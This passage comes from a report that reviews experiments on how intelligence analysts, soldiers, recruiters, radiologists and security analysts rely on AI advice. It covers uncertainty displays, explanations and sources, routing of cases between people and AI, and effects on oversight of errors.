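No display made people significantly more accurate. Shading words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 per cent. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, but it can mislead because it reflects the probability the model gave a word, not the probability that a fact is correct. A model that divides probability between "fuel" and "petrol" gives each a fairly low value even though no fact is in doubt. The wrong word "force" in the fuel summary, however, might be left unshaded.

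People who saw the diagram of arguments opened a source link on 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent for those who saw no uncertainty, and they ran fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer without looking elsewhere. The search data give this some support, since people with the diagram searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The diagram looks like the best display for an analyst because it breaks the answer into parts that can fail separately, but people who had it were no more accurate, and every score in it came from the model itself. If the model's interpretation of the intercept was wrong, its score could still be high, giving the analyst another reason not to open the source.

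Detailed scores might work better if each appeared next to the passage it referred to, so that a low score prompted the reader to check that passage immediately, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that expose errors

An explanation could help analysts notice a wrong answer, or it could simply persuade them to accept it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on three tasks where people and a pre-chatbot AI were about equally accurate. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the accuracy of the person and AI together.

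The same thing happens with language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population. The answers came from ChatGPT in 2024, and the researchers arranged for half to be wrong. Each answer appeared either alone or with a paragraph of explanation, three web links, or both.

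| | Answer alone | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

Explanations raised agreement with the AI in both rows. At these rates, adding an explanation to a bare answer improves average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 29 per cent of the time, simply because people follow the AI more often. An agency could easily mistake that improvement for better judgement. When the AI was wrong, people found the right answer 17 per cent of the time with an explanation and 22 per cent without one.

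Showing sources made people more likely to agree with the AI's right answers and less likely to agree with its wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources produces more right answers than sources alone if the AI is right more than about 57 per cent of the time, as a good model usually is. But people shown only sources caught 32 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 23 per cent for people shown both, and catching wrong answers matters more where someone may have planted the error.

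Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source. When the AI was wrong, people got the answer right 37 per cent of the time if they clicked a link and 24 per cent if they didn't, though more careful people may also be more likely to click. Most answers in these cases were still wrong after someone had opened a source, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. The links led to whole web pages, so people still had to find the relevant passage.

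When the AI was wrong, links also raised people's confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Several participants said they found an answer more credible simply because it had sources. An AI summary with footnotes that nobody opens could therefore be more dangerous than one without footnotes. Links need to be accurate and quick to check, and the workflow needs to include somebody opening them.

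Three of the 12 wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. The one about Brazil said "yes" but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People accepted these answers 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions. In the fuel example, it could put "the force holds four days' fuel" beside a later line that attributes the figure to one brigade. None of the correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how many correct answers people would reject because of a harmless slip.

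An explanation is also not a record of how the model reached its answer. In a preliminary study, nine of 16 people treated ChatGPT's explanations as at least partly that, and Kim and colleagues warn that users cannot reliably check whether they are. If an editor asks why the tool rated an attack unlikely, the reasons it gives may have had nothing to do with the rating.

Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone but the explanation was easy to check. Similarly, an analyst can spot a mistake more easily when an explanation quotes its source, such as "Intercept 14, line 6: '3rd Brigade has four days' fuel'", than when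 it only says "The force's logistics are weak", which gives the analyst nothing to compare with the evidence.

A few studies found that explanations had little effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing its explanation, although they were more confident. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found no evidence of even that rise in confidence. Zhang and colleagues also tried a chart showing how much each fact had contributed to the model's guess. It didn't help people judge when to follow the model, but only nine people used it.

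### Showing the AI's estimate, hiding it or letting it decide

With all these displays, a person judges every case. Agarwal and colleagues asked more broadly whether the AI should decide each case, a person should decide it alone, or a person should decide it after seeing the AI's estimate.

The task was to classify statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers recalibrated these estimates against the known answers. If the AI gives a probability of *x*, following it gives the right answer with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The researchers then needed to know *V*(*x*), how often a person who sees *x* gets the answer right.

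To measure it, they showed 1,501 Americans the AI's estimate on 30 statements each in July 2024. Participants could search the web and earned more for accuracy. Overall they were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3 per cent. The similar averages concealed a useful difference:

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy if one follows the AI | Accuracy of people who see the estimate |
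|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident, with crossover points at about 33 and 69 per cent.

With *V* in hand, the researchers could predict how well a design would work before trying it. They worked out which estimates people would see under that design, averaged *V* over them, and used the AI's own accuracy for any cases it decided. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on the wording or on which other cases the AI has already taken. In September 2024 they tested the predictions on 2,000 new participants:

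| Design | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |

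The last design did best, but its lead over the one above it could be due to chance. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, the remaining estimates were close to 50 per cent and gave people little information. Both designs also cut the average time spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20 or less, because nobody looked at the cases that the AI decided.

If a person has to decide every case, as the CIA's promises suggest for important judgements, showing the AI's estimate is better than hiding it. Showing the exact percentage worked no better than showing low, middle or high, so an agency could use those three levels, provided they were calibrated.

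Participants gave the AI too little weight mainly because they trusted their own research too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. In Agarwal's earlier experiment with professional radiologists, distrust of the AI was the main problem. An agency would need to know which problem is greater among its analysts, because feedback on their past judgements would help with overconfidence, and evidence of the AI's accuracy would help with distrust.

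The best statistical combination of people's judgements and the AI's reached 75.3 per cent, hardly better than the winning design. This seems to be evidence against asking people for a judgement and combining it with the AI's, but the participants had already seen the AI's estimate when they gave those judgements, so the study did not test a workflow in which people judge independently first.

For the 2026 version, Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. Sol alone classified 86.4 per cent of statements correctly. If people saw its estimates and made every decision, predicted accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent. The best design would still leave 13.9 per cent of the statements to people, but its predicted accuracy is only 86.7 per cent. These predictions are based on how people behaved in 2024, not on a new experiment. Problems with the answer key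 may also make them less reliable. When the researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

The winning design worked because the fact-checker's confidence was a fair guide to its accuracy, since nobody was trying to fool it. In intelligence work, planted reports can make an AI confident and wrong. Software that sent only uncertain cases to analysts would keep those reports away from the people most likely to question them. An agency could still let the AI decide routine cases with known error rates, such as sorting vehicle photographs. Questions that could change a warning of attack should go to an analyst however confident the AI is.

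## Trials with intelligence analysts and military personnel

Most participants in the experiments so far were members of the public, whose tasks ranged from pricing houses to choosing medicine for aliens. The few studies with soldiers and analysts are closer to the case of the six brigades, but the one with the most realistic task tested intelligence students rather than working analysts.

### Half an hour with fifty articles

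In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (2025), Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues gave 30 German soldiers half an hour to brief a commander on a chemical attack. The soldiers were in their twenties or early thirties and were taking a master's course in intelligence and security studies. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. A technical problem removed one person, leaving 14 with the AI and 15 without.

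The attack took place in April 2017, when sarin gas killed at least 86 people in Khan Shaykhun, in north-western Syria. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran said ordinary bombs had hit an insurgent gas store. Participants had 50 news articles. About a third were directly useful, another third mentioned the attack only in passing, and the rest contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas" but were unrelated to the attack. Participants spent 25 minutes answering questions in their own words, citing a source for each answer, and five minutes rating how likely various statements were.

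The AI tool, deepCOM, used a language model to give referenced answers to typed questions and to summarise each article. It also highlighted names, places and dates. The other group had the same screen with a keyword search, and saw the first words of each paragraph instead of a summary. Seven experienced military analysts did the task without AI or a time limit, taking nearly four hours on average. Their answers were used as the answer key.

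| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the questions | 18.2 | 11.5 |
| Distance from the experts' probability ratings (lower is better) | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Distance from the experts' confidence ratings (lower is better) | 1.09 | 1.04 |

The AI group scored almost 60 per cent higher on the questions. Because the groups were so small, the true gain could be from about two to 12 points, but it is unlikely to be zero. The improvement in probability ratings only just reached statistical significance, and the difference in confidence ratings could easily be due to chance.

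The gain was clearest on questions with short factual answers, such as "insurgents" or "between 100 and 400". On questions that needed a longer argument, the difference was not significant, and Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as the information becomes more complex and ambiguous. That would fit the distinction between puzzles and mysteries, with the tool helping more on questions about the brigades' fuel than on questions about the president's intentions. But the AI group also averaged higher on the longer questions, and most of those came late in the session, when both groups were running out of time, so the experiment may have been too small and too short to show a benefit.

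The AI search made errors on two trick questions, though the researchers had not planted any errors deliberately. One question asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The right answer to both was "none", but the AI search got them wrong because it always found a passage that looked like an answer. Comparing how often each group gave those wrong answers would have been a good test of overreliance, but Nitzl and colleagues don't report how many participants followed the AI.

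Participants did notice more obvious errors. Three said they had meant to use the highlighted names to find relevant articles but gave up when the tool made mistakes such as labelling people as places. Such mistakes are easier to spot than a wrong answer with a reference beside it, which looks the same as a correct one.

The summaries mainly shortened sentences instead of rewriting them, because earlier versions that used the model's own words had added material from its training data. Shortening makes invented facts less likely, but it can also mislead. If an intercept says "the 3rd Brigade has fuel for four days", a summary that drops "the 3rd Brigade" could lead an analyst to attribute the fuel supply to the wrong unit.

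Nitzl and colleagues also suggest that AI could save time, since the AI group took 30 minutes and the experts took nearly four hours. This comparison doesn't show that AI saves time, because the group without AI also had 30 minutes and the experts were free to be thorough.

One of the four authors worked at Aleph Alpha, a German company that develops language models. The article calls the tool proprietary without saying who built it and declares no commercial conflict of interest, so readers can't tell how independent the test was.

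The trial is good evidence that such a tool can improve quick answers to factual questions, but it doesn't show whether the soldiers stayed engaged and thought for themselves. Someone could have scored well by rewording the AI's answer and citing the reference it supplied, and the paper does not report which articles people opened.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

To measure how much people rely on advice, researchers must control when the advice is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) did this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which reports an experiment with about 9,000 members of the public, all adults, in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a drawing of an aircraft and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile.

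After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They gave an answer, usually saw a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The recommendation supposedly came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. In fact there was no AI, and the researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong.

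Horowitz and Kahn scored people's background in AI by combining questions about their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. After seeing the AI's advice, people with the lowest scores switched 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that people learn its limits as they gain more knowledge.

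But half of the advice was right, so people who switch often may be correcting their own mistakes. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in practice. When those with little AI background changed their answer, they moved from wrong to right about half the time, compared with nearly 70 per cent of the time for those with the most background. So knowing about AI may help people tell good advice from bad, which is more useful than making them switch less.

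Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice aircraft right switched to the AI's answer 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for people who got none right. On average, participants identified 53 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, little better than guessing. Many of them therefore had little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's, unlike an analyst who has studied one country's army for ten years.

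### What West Point cadets did differently

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
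| AI background score (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice | 18% | 8% |

The last row covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the drawing. It adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

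The public and the cadets seemed equally reluctant to accept correct advice. Kahn and colleagues found that the public rejected it in 45 per cent of trials and the cadets in 44 per cent. They concluded that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not help them to accept good advice.

That count looks wrong, however. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so 45 per cent of all trials is about nine-tenths of those with correct advice. Cadets who had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft would usually have chosen the correct answer before the AI gave it, so they would have had no advice to reject. The number of trials is also about what one would expect if Kahn and colleagues had included every easy round with AI advice, not just those in which the AI contradicted the first answer. The figure therefore probably includes many cases in which people kept a correct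 answer that the AI had confirmed, which makes it poor evidence about underreliance.

The finding on wrong advice is more robust. Wrong advice can mislead people only when their first answer was right. The cadets probably gave more right first answers and so had more chances to be misled, so their real advantage may be larger than the table shows.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they did not test this. There are other possible reasons. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were all at one American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Cadets may also have taken the task more seriously because they expect to command soldiers. The cadets did know more about AI, but AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the researchers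 allowed for the other differences. (The researchers tested for a straight-line relationship, so they could have missed a rise and fall like the one in the earlier survey.) The study therefore gives little support for sending analysts on AI courses.

The cadets also responded more to what they were told about the adviser's testing. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when told it had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. For the public, the rates were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The overall switching rates in the study's summary tables are about twice as high as those in the text, but they are also lower for cadets than for the public.

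Kahn and colleagues treat this response to testing as a sign of good judgement, which it would be if the label were true. But the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other. The cadets were like an analyst who sees a badly calibrated "90%" and sensibly believes it. People who take test results seriously are easier to mislead with false ones, so an agency with analysts like these has more reason to make sure its labels are accurate.

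In both aircraft studies, everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the 8 per cent figure describes cadets working in that order. Cadets who saw the AI's answer straight away might have followed it more often. The studies also could not measure errors of omission, because when no advice appeared, participants had no chance to change their answer.

### Targets that the machine misses

Zoe Gastelum, Laura Matzen and their colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear security work for the US government, have studied errors of omission directly. Their research concerned nuclear safeguards, the international checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards analysts look through large numbers of images, and a model that marks the relevant objects could save them much time. The researchers wanted to know what happens when the model is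 wrong.

Researchers drew boxes on images to imitate a model's output, which let them choose the errors. Participants searched for a letter T among many Ls in one version, and for the curved cooling towers found at many power stations in another. Some kinds of model error harmed people's performance more than others, and the size of the harm depended on the model's overall accuracy. Experts who searched for cooling towers showed a similar pattern to people who searched for letters, so the letter task seems to be a reasonable stand-in for experts' image searches.

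Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues published five more experiments with the letters in 2024. People consistently found it harder to notice a target the model had missed than a box in the wrong place. They did better overall when the model was more accurate, but in many cases they were also more likely to overlook its errors. Warning them about a particular kind of error made very little difference.

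The difference between the two kinds of error makes sense, because a box around an empty field prompts the analyst to look there, but nothing on the screen points to bridging equipment that the model has missed. To find it, the analyst has to search the image unaided, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

A single figure for *r*, the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong output, can therefore be misleading. If a reviewer catches 90 per cent of false alarms but only 40 per cent of missed targets, and the model makes equal numbers of each error, *r* is 65 per cent. Suppose analysts complain about false alarms, and engineers respond by making the model more cautious about flagging targets, so that nine in ten of its remaining errors are missed targets. *r* then falls to 45 per cent, although the reviewer is just as careful as before. The change could still be worthwhile if it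 reduced the total number of errors, but an agency that tested its reviewers only with false alarms would not detect the fall in *r*.

These experiments used fixed targets that people could recognise at a glance. The cable about fresh blood is harder to recognise, because an analyst who sees it must also realise that it matters. The result on warnings still suggests that telling analysts to watch for omissions will do little on its own.

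### Whether a set procedure improves judgement

Intelligence agencies had methods for making analysts think actively long before they had AI. Researchers have tested one of these methods, the analysis of competing hypotheses, on analysts. If filling in its matrix by hand made people more accurate, that would be a strong reason not to let software do it.

The trials do not show that the analysis of competing hypotheses improves analysts' judgement. In a study published in 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. The task included probabilities, so the researchers could calculate how likely each hypothesis was. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

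Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami had reached a similar result in 2018. They compared two groups of analysts from the same intake. One group used the method, which they had just learned, while the other had not learned it and was not told to use any particular method. The trained group was better at judging which pieces of information were useful, but the untrained group was slightly more accurate. In a 2019 experiment, Martha Whitesmith tested the version taught to British analysts and found no significant reduction in confirmation bias or in the influence of the order in which evidence arrived.

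One likely reason is that the matrix records whether an item fits a hypothesis but not how strongly it counts for or against it. In the brigades matrix, the marks for the blood deliveries and the television footage cancel out, although together the two items tripled the odds of an attack in the earlier weight-of-evidence calculation. An analyst who counts marks can lose that information even after filling in every cell carefully.

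In the 2018 study, correcting and averaging the analysts' probabilities helped more than the procedure did. Analysts often gave probabilities that did not add up to 100 per cent. For example, an analyst might give an exercise 50 per cent, an attack 40 and a bluff 30, which makes 120. The smallest correction subtracts about 6.7 points from each, leaving roughly 43, 33 and 23. Making this kind of correction and then averaging the analysts' answers cut the average error by 61 per cent.

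Averaging estimates works because different people's mistakes partly cancel out. If the analysts have all seen the same AI estimate, they will tend to share its mistakes, and averaging can't remove those. Having analysts record their own estimates before seeing the AI's would therefore be useful even if none of them changed their mind afterwards, because the agency would have separate judgements to combine.

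These trials were small and used artificial problems that supplied all the hypotheses and evidence. They could not test whether the method makes an analyst think of a possibility that everyone else has missed, or whether a completed matrix helps an editor find a weak argument, which may be its real benefits. But the results are a reason not to assume that more visible effort means better judgement, and to test evaluative AI, whose screen looks much like the matrix, for accuracy as well as for how much evidence people read.

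### Software that maps an argument

A different approach is to have software track the argument as the analyst makes it. Alice Toniolo and colleagues published an expert evaluation of one such tool, CISpaces, in 2023. Analysts arrange claims and evidence in a diagram and mark which items support or contradict each other. The software then works out which conclusions are compatible. For instance, an analyst could link the fuel figure to the claim that an attack is unlikely, then add a report of supply trucks that contradicts the link. The program would show that the conclusion no longer follows unless the analyst answers the objection.

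*GroundWork* (2026) describes a newer tool that combines a similar diagram with a language model. In its intelligence example, an analyst uses five public reports on the supply of rare-earth magnets, including ones from the US Geological Survey and the research institute RAND. The analyst writes two competing judgements about the next five years, and a matrix shows how each part of the argument bears on each judgement. Neither judgement is well supported, and the evidence does not favour either. The analyst would not have seen this if the tool had only recommended the better-scoring judgement.

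Both tools leave the analyst with real work to do, but their evaluations relied on expert opinion and worked examples, which are weaker evidence than a trial with a comparison group. Experts can say whether a tool fits the way they work and which features they would ignore. But their approval is a poor guide to how well they would perform with it, as it was for the prompts tested earlier. A worked example shows the tool being used as its designers intended. A busy analyst might instead accept every link that the language model proposes and produce a diagram of the model's argument rather than their own.

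### Comments on a draft the analyst has written

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, has funded a programme called *REASON* (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online). The analyst writes the report, and the software comments on the draft's evidence and reasoning, much as a grammar checker comments on grammar.

Steven Rieber, who ran the programme, described how this would work in DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*. An analyst finishes a draft and presses a button to get comments. One comment points to a report the analyst had not noticed, which contradicts the draft's main claim, and the analyst lowers their stated confidence. In the brigades example, this could be the cable about fresh blood. Other comments would identify strengths and weaknesses in the logic, such as the step from four days' fuel to "no attack". The analyst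 can ignore any of the comments.

Rieber had earlier introduced analysts to structured techniques and found that they seldom had time to use them. The *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) for Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online (REASON)* (2023), the official call for proposals published in SAM Daily, makes the same point and says that many of the methods are "not widely used" as a result. It suggests that running effective structured techniques automatically could generate some comments. The trials above raise a problem for this idea, because automating the analysis of competing hypotheses would save time on a procedure that has not been shown to make analysts more accurate.

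The programme's design resembles an independent-first workflow, because the analyst has to form a view before the software has anything to comment on. IARPA intends the software to work on demand while the report is still in progress, so analysts who would be reluctant to revise a finished draft could ask for comments early.

The design also depends on the analyst having written the draft. When Rieber gave the interview, he thought software that could write high-quality analytic reports was still a long way off. Agencies have since begun adding tools that help with drafting. An analyst could now have one AI write the draft and another comment on it, then accept the comments. The screen would look the same as Rieber described, but nobody would have made the independent judgement that the comments were meant to improve.

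IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) gives the false reporting on Iraqi weapons as an example of what the programme should help to prevent. Almost all of the US information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Software that finds contrary evidence might have helped, but it can't make analysts believe that evidence or make agencies pass it on. By IARPA's own account, people discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and policymakers never received the evidence that Curveball was a fabricator.

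IARPA planned to have an independent team test whether the systems helped analysts to find valuable evidence, identify strengths and weaknesses in reasoning, and write better reports. It said at the start that success was not guaranteed. The programme was to run in two phases, of 24 and 18 months. Proposals closed on 8 May 2023, so on that schedule the work would end in November 2026 at the earliest. IARPA's programme page gives no results, and searches in October 2026 found none published elsewhere, so for now REASON is evidence only of what the agencies wanted to build.

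Improvements in reasoning are difficult to test because somebody has to decide what counts as better. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* examines whether Directive 203, the US analytic standard, can serve as the measure. It starts with problems that contain all the information needed to solve them and, unlike most real assessments, have a standard for judging the answer. Researchers can then compare a grader's marks with the quality of the solution.

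Better reports would also not prove that analysts were more engaged. An analyst who knows that the software will look for contrary evidence may stop looking for it, and the finished report could still improve because the software searches well. Researchers could detect this by recording which source reports analysts opened before they pressed the button, and checking whether they opened fewer over several months. They could also plant some bad comments among the good ones, such as one citing a cable that seems to contradict the draft but refers to another country's army, and count how many analysts changed their judgement because of them.

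## Field evidence from other professions, including effects on skill

Analysts who use an AI tool every day may gradually stop looking for contrary evidence, but an hour-long laboratory study can't show this. Researchers have studied recruiters, radiologists, security analysts and doctors who look for bowel cancer as they worked with AI. The studies of recruiters, radiologists and security analysts were experiments, so they show how trained people use AI on familiar work but not how months of use change them. Only the studies of bowel doctors followed people through their ordinary working weeks.

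### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

A more accurate AI gives people less reason to check it, so a person and an AI together could in theory do worse when the AI improves. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters hired at their usual rates. Each judged only the mathematical ability of 44 applicants for a software job. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters clicked to reveal parts of each CV, which let him measure their effort by clicks and time spent.

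He randomly gave them no AI, one that was right 75 per cent of the time, one that was right 85 per cent of the time or one that was almost never wrong. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and had 12 practice applications with feedback. These are the approximate results for the other 32:

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
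| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 per cent AI, a gap too large to put down to chance. The difference in clicks could easily be due to chance, so they seem to have spent the extra time on much the same information.

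The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate, but the gap appears only on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, and even there it is borderline statistically significant. When decisions were scored only as right or wrong, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Two of the figures also look odd together. If recruiters followed an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time in only 53 per cent of cases, and were themselves right 75 per cent of the time, they must have corrected about 95 per cent of its errors and overturned about 31 per cent of its right answers. That is hard to believe of people who were right 72 per cent of the time without the AI, so the measure of following may not be a simple count of matching decisions.

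Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes the more basic criticism that the 85 per cent accurate AI would have done far better without the recruiters, who lowered its accuracy to 74 per cent. Recruiters with the near-perfect AI knew that it was right more than 99 per cent of the time but still overruled it in about 15 per cent of cases. Collins argues that the firm should remove people from this task.

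Collins also doubts that the accuracy figures caused the difference in effort. The instructions said that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Either the wording or the numbers could have made people try harder. He expects the findings about time to hold up if the experiment is repeated, but not those about accuracy.

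His criticism is right for any question on which an agency knows the AI's accuracy and nobody is trying to fool it. It also rules out buying a worse AI to keep analysts attentive, since people using the weaker AI took 50% longer with no measurable gain. If the wording did matter, a frank description of a good tool's mistakes might produce the same extra effort, though nobody has tested that.

Recruiters, like analysts, judge from incomplete files and choose how much of each file to read. But these recruiters practised with feedback, whereas an analyst assessing the president's intentions gets neither feedback nor an accuracy figure.

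### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, updated in August 2026) describes the experiment with the radiologists mentioned earlier, who gave AI predictions too little weight. The 227 radiologists used chest X-rays to estimate the probability that patients had certain conditions. Some of the time they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's probabilities or both. The AI was an image classifier from 2019 that used only the X-ray. "Accuracy" here means agreement with five experienced chest specialists who assessed the same cases.

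The AI rated a patient with a condition as more likely to have it than a patient without it 85 per cent of the time, and did better than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Combining its predictions with theirs in the best possible way would have raised the figure from 85 to 88 per cent, so the radiologists' predictions contained useful information that the AI's did not.

Yet showing them the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI rated a condition as very unlikely and reduced it when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Showing them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

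Laziness is a poor explanation. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, the radiologists took slightly longer with the AI than without it, and they did about as well as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues instead looked at how each radiologist's estimate for a patient changed when the AI's prediction was available. They described the change with this equation:

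log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × weight of the AI's evidence + *d* × log odds from one's own reading.

Someone who combines the two correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that adds to their own. The radiologists' *b* was smaller than their *d*, so they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the AI's prediction as a separate piece of evidence, when much of it came from the X-ray they had just read.

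In the brigades case, suppose an analyst has read the intercepts and puts the chance of attack at 20 per cent. An AI has read the same intercepts, and its output would triple the odds if it were independent evidence. If the AI has found nothing that the analyst missed, the analyst should stay at 20 per cent. An analyst who treats the output as independent will move to 43 per cent. One who also gives it only half the weight they think it deserves will move to 30 per cent, which is still too high even though they trusted the AI less than they thought they should.

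Telling this analyst to trust the AI more would make the estimate worse. It would be more useful to list the reports behind the AI's estimate and mark the ones the analyst had already counted.

Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should decide each case, allowing for the cost of radiologists' time. Because radiologists combined the evidence badly, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. If radiologists learned to combine it correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI.

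Like these radiologists, analysts know things the AI doesn't and read many of the same sources it does. But the experiment involved no deliberate deception, and its list of conditions was fixed, so nobody had to think of a new one. The AI also gave only probabilities. A language model's argument might lead people to give its conclusion more weight, or it might help them see that they have already counted the same evidence.

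### Security analysts and the emails ranked harmless

Security analysts sort through emails that employees have reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. Most of the reports are false alarms. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested whether Microsoft's AI agent helps analysts sort them. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

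In the trial, 167 professional analysts each reviewed a queue of 25 real emails. One group did this in random order without AI. A second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it called malicious first. A third saw the emails in the same order as the second, without knowing that an AI had chosen it. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and catching a malicious email earned four times as much as clearing a harmless one.

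Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it. That figure holds only if the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails in the pool, only 11 of which were malicious. At the 80 per cent accuracy that Microsoft measured on larger samples, the gain falls to about five times. If malicious emails are also more common, at one in five, it falls to about three times.

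About four-fifths of the gain came from leaving emails unread. In normal use, the agent closes the reports it considers harmless, and analysts never see them. In the trial, analysts read the whole queue, and Bono calculated how much time they would have saved by skipping those reports. Analysts took about as long to read the whole queue with the agent as without it.

Because the agent had made no errors, Bono planted some. He reversed the verdict on two emails in each queue and attached a plausible reason from a similar email. The table shows how often analysts reached the same verdict as the agent, including those who could not see it:

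| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", rightly | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", rightly | 86% | 65% |
| "Harmless", wrongly | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the two "harmless" rows are too large to be chance. Analysts using the agent did not accept its malicious verdicts without scrutiny, and they spent about 50 per cent longer on malicious emails than the group without AI. But they missed 46 per cent of the malicious emails that the agent had labelled harmless, compared with 17 per cent for the group without AI. They also raised far fewer false alarms, so their attention had shifted to the emails the agent flagged.

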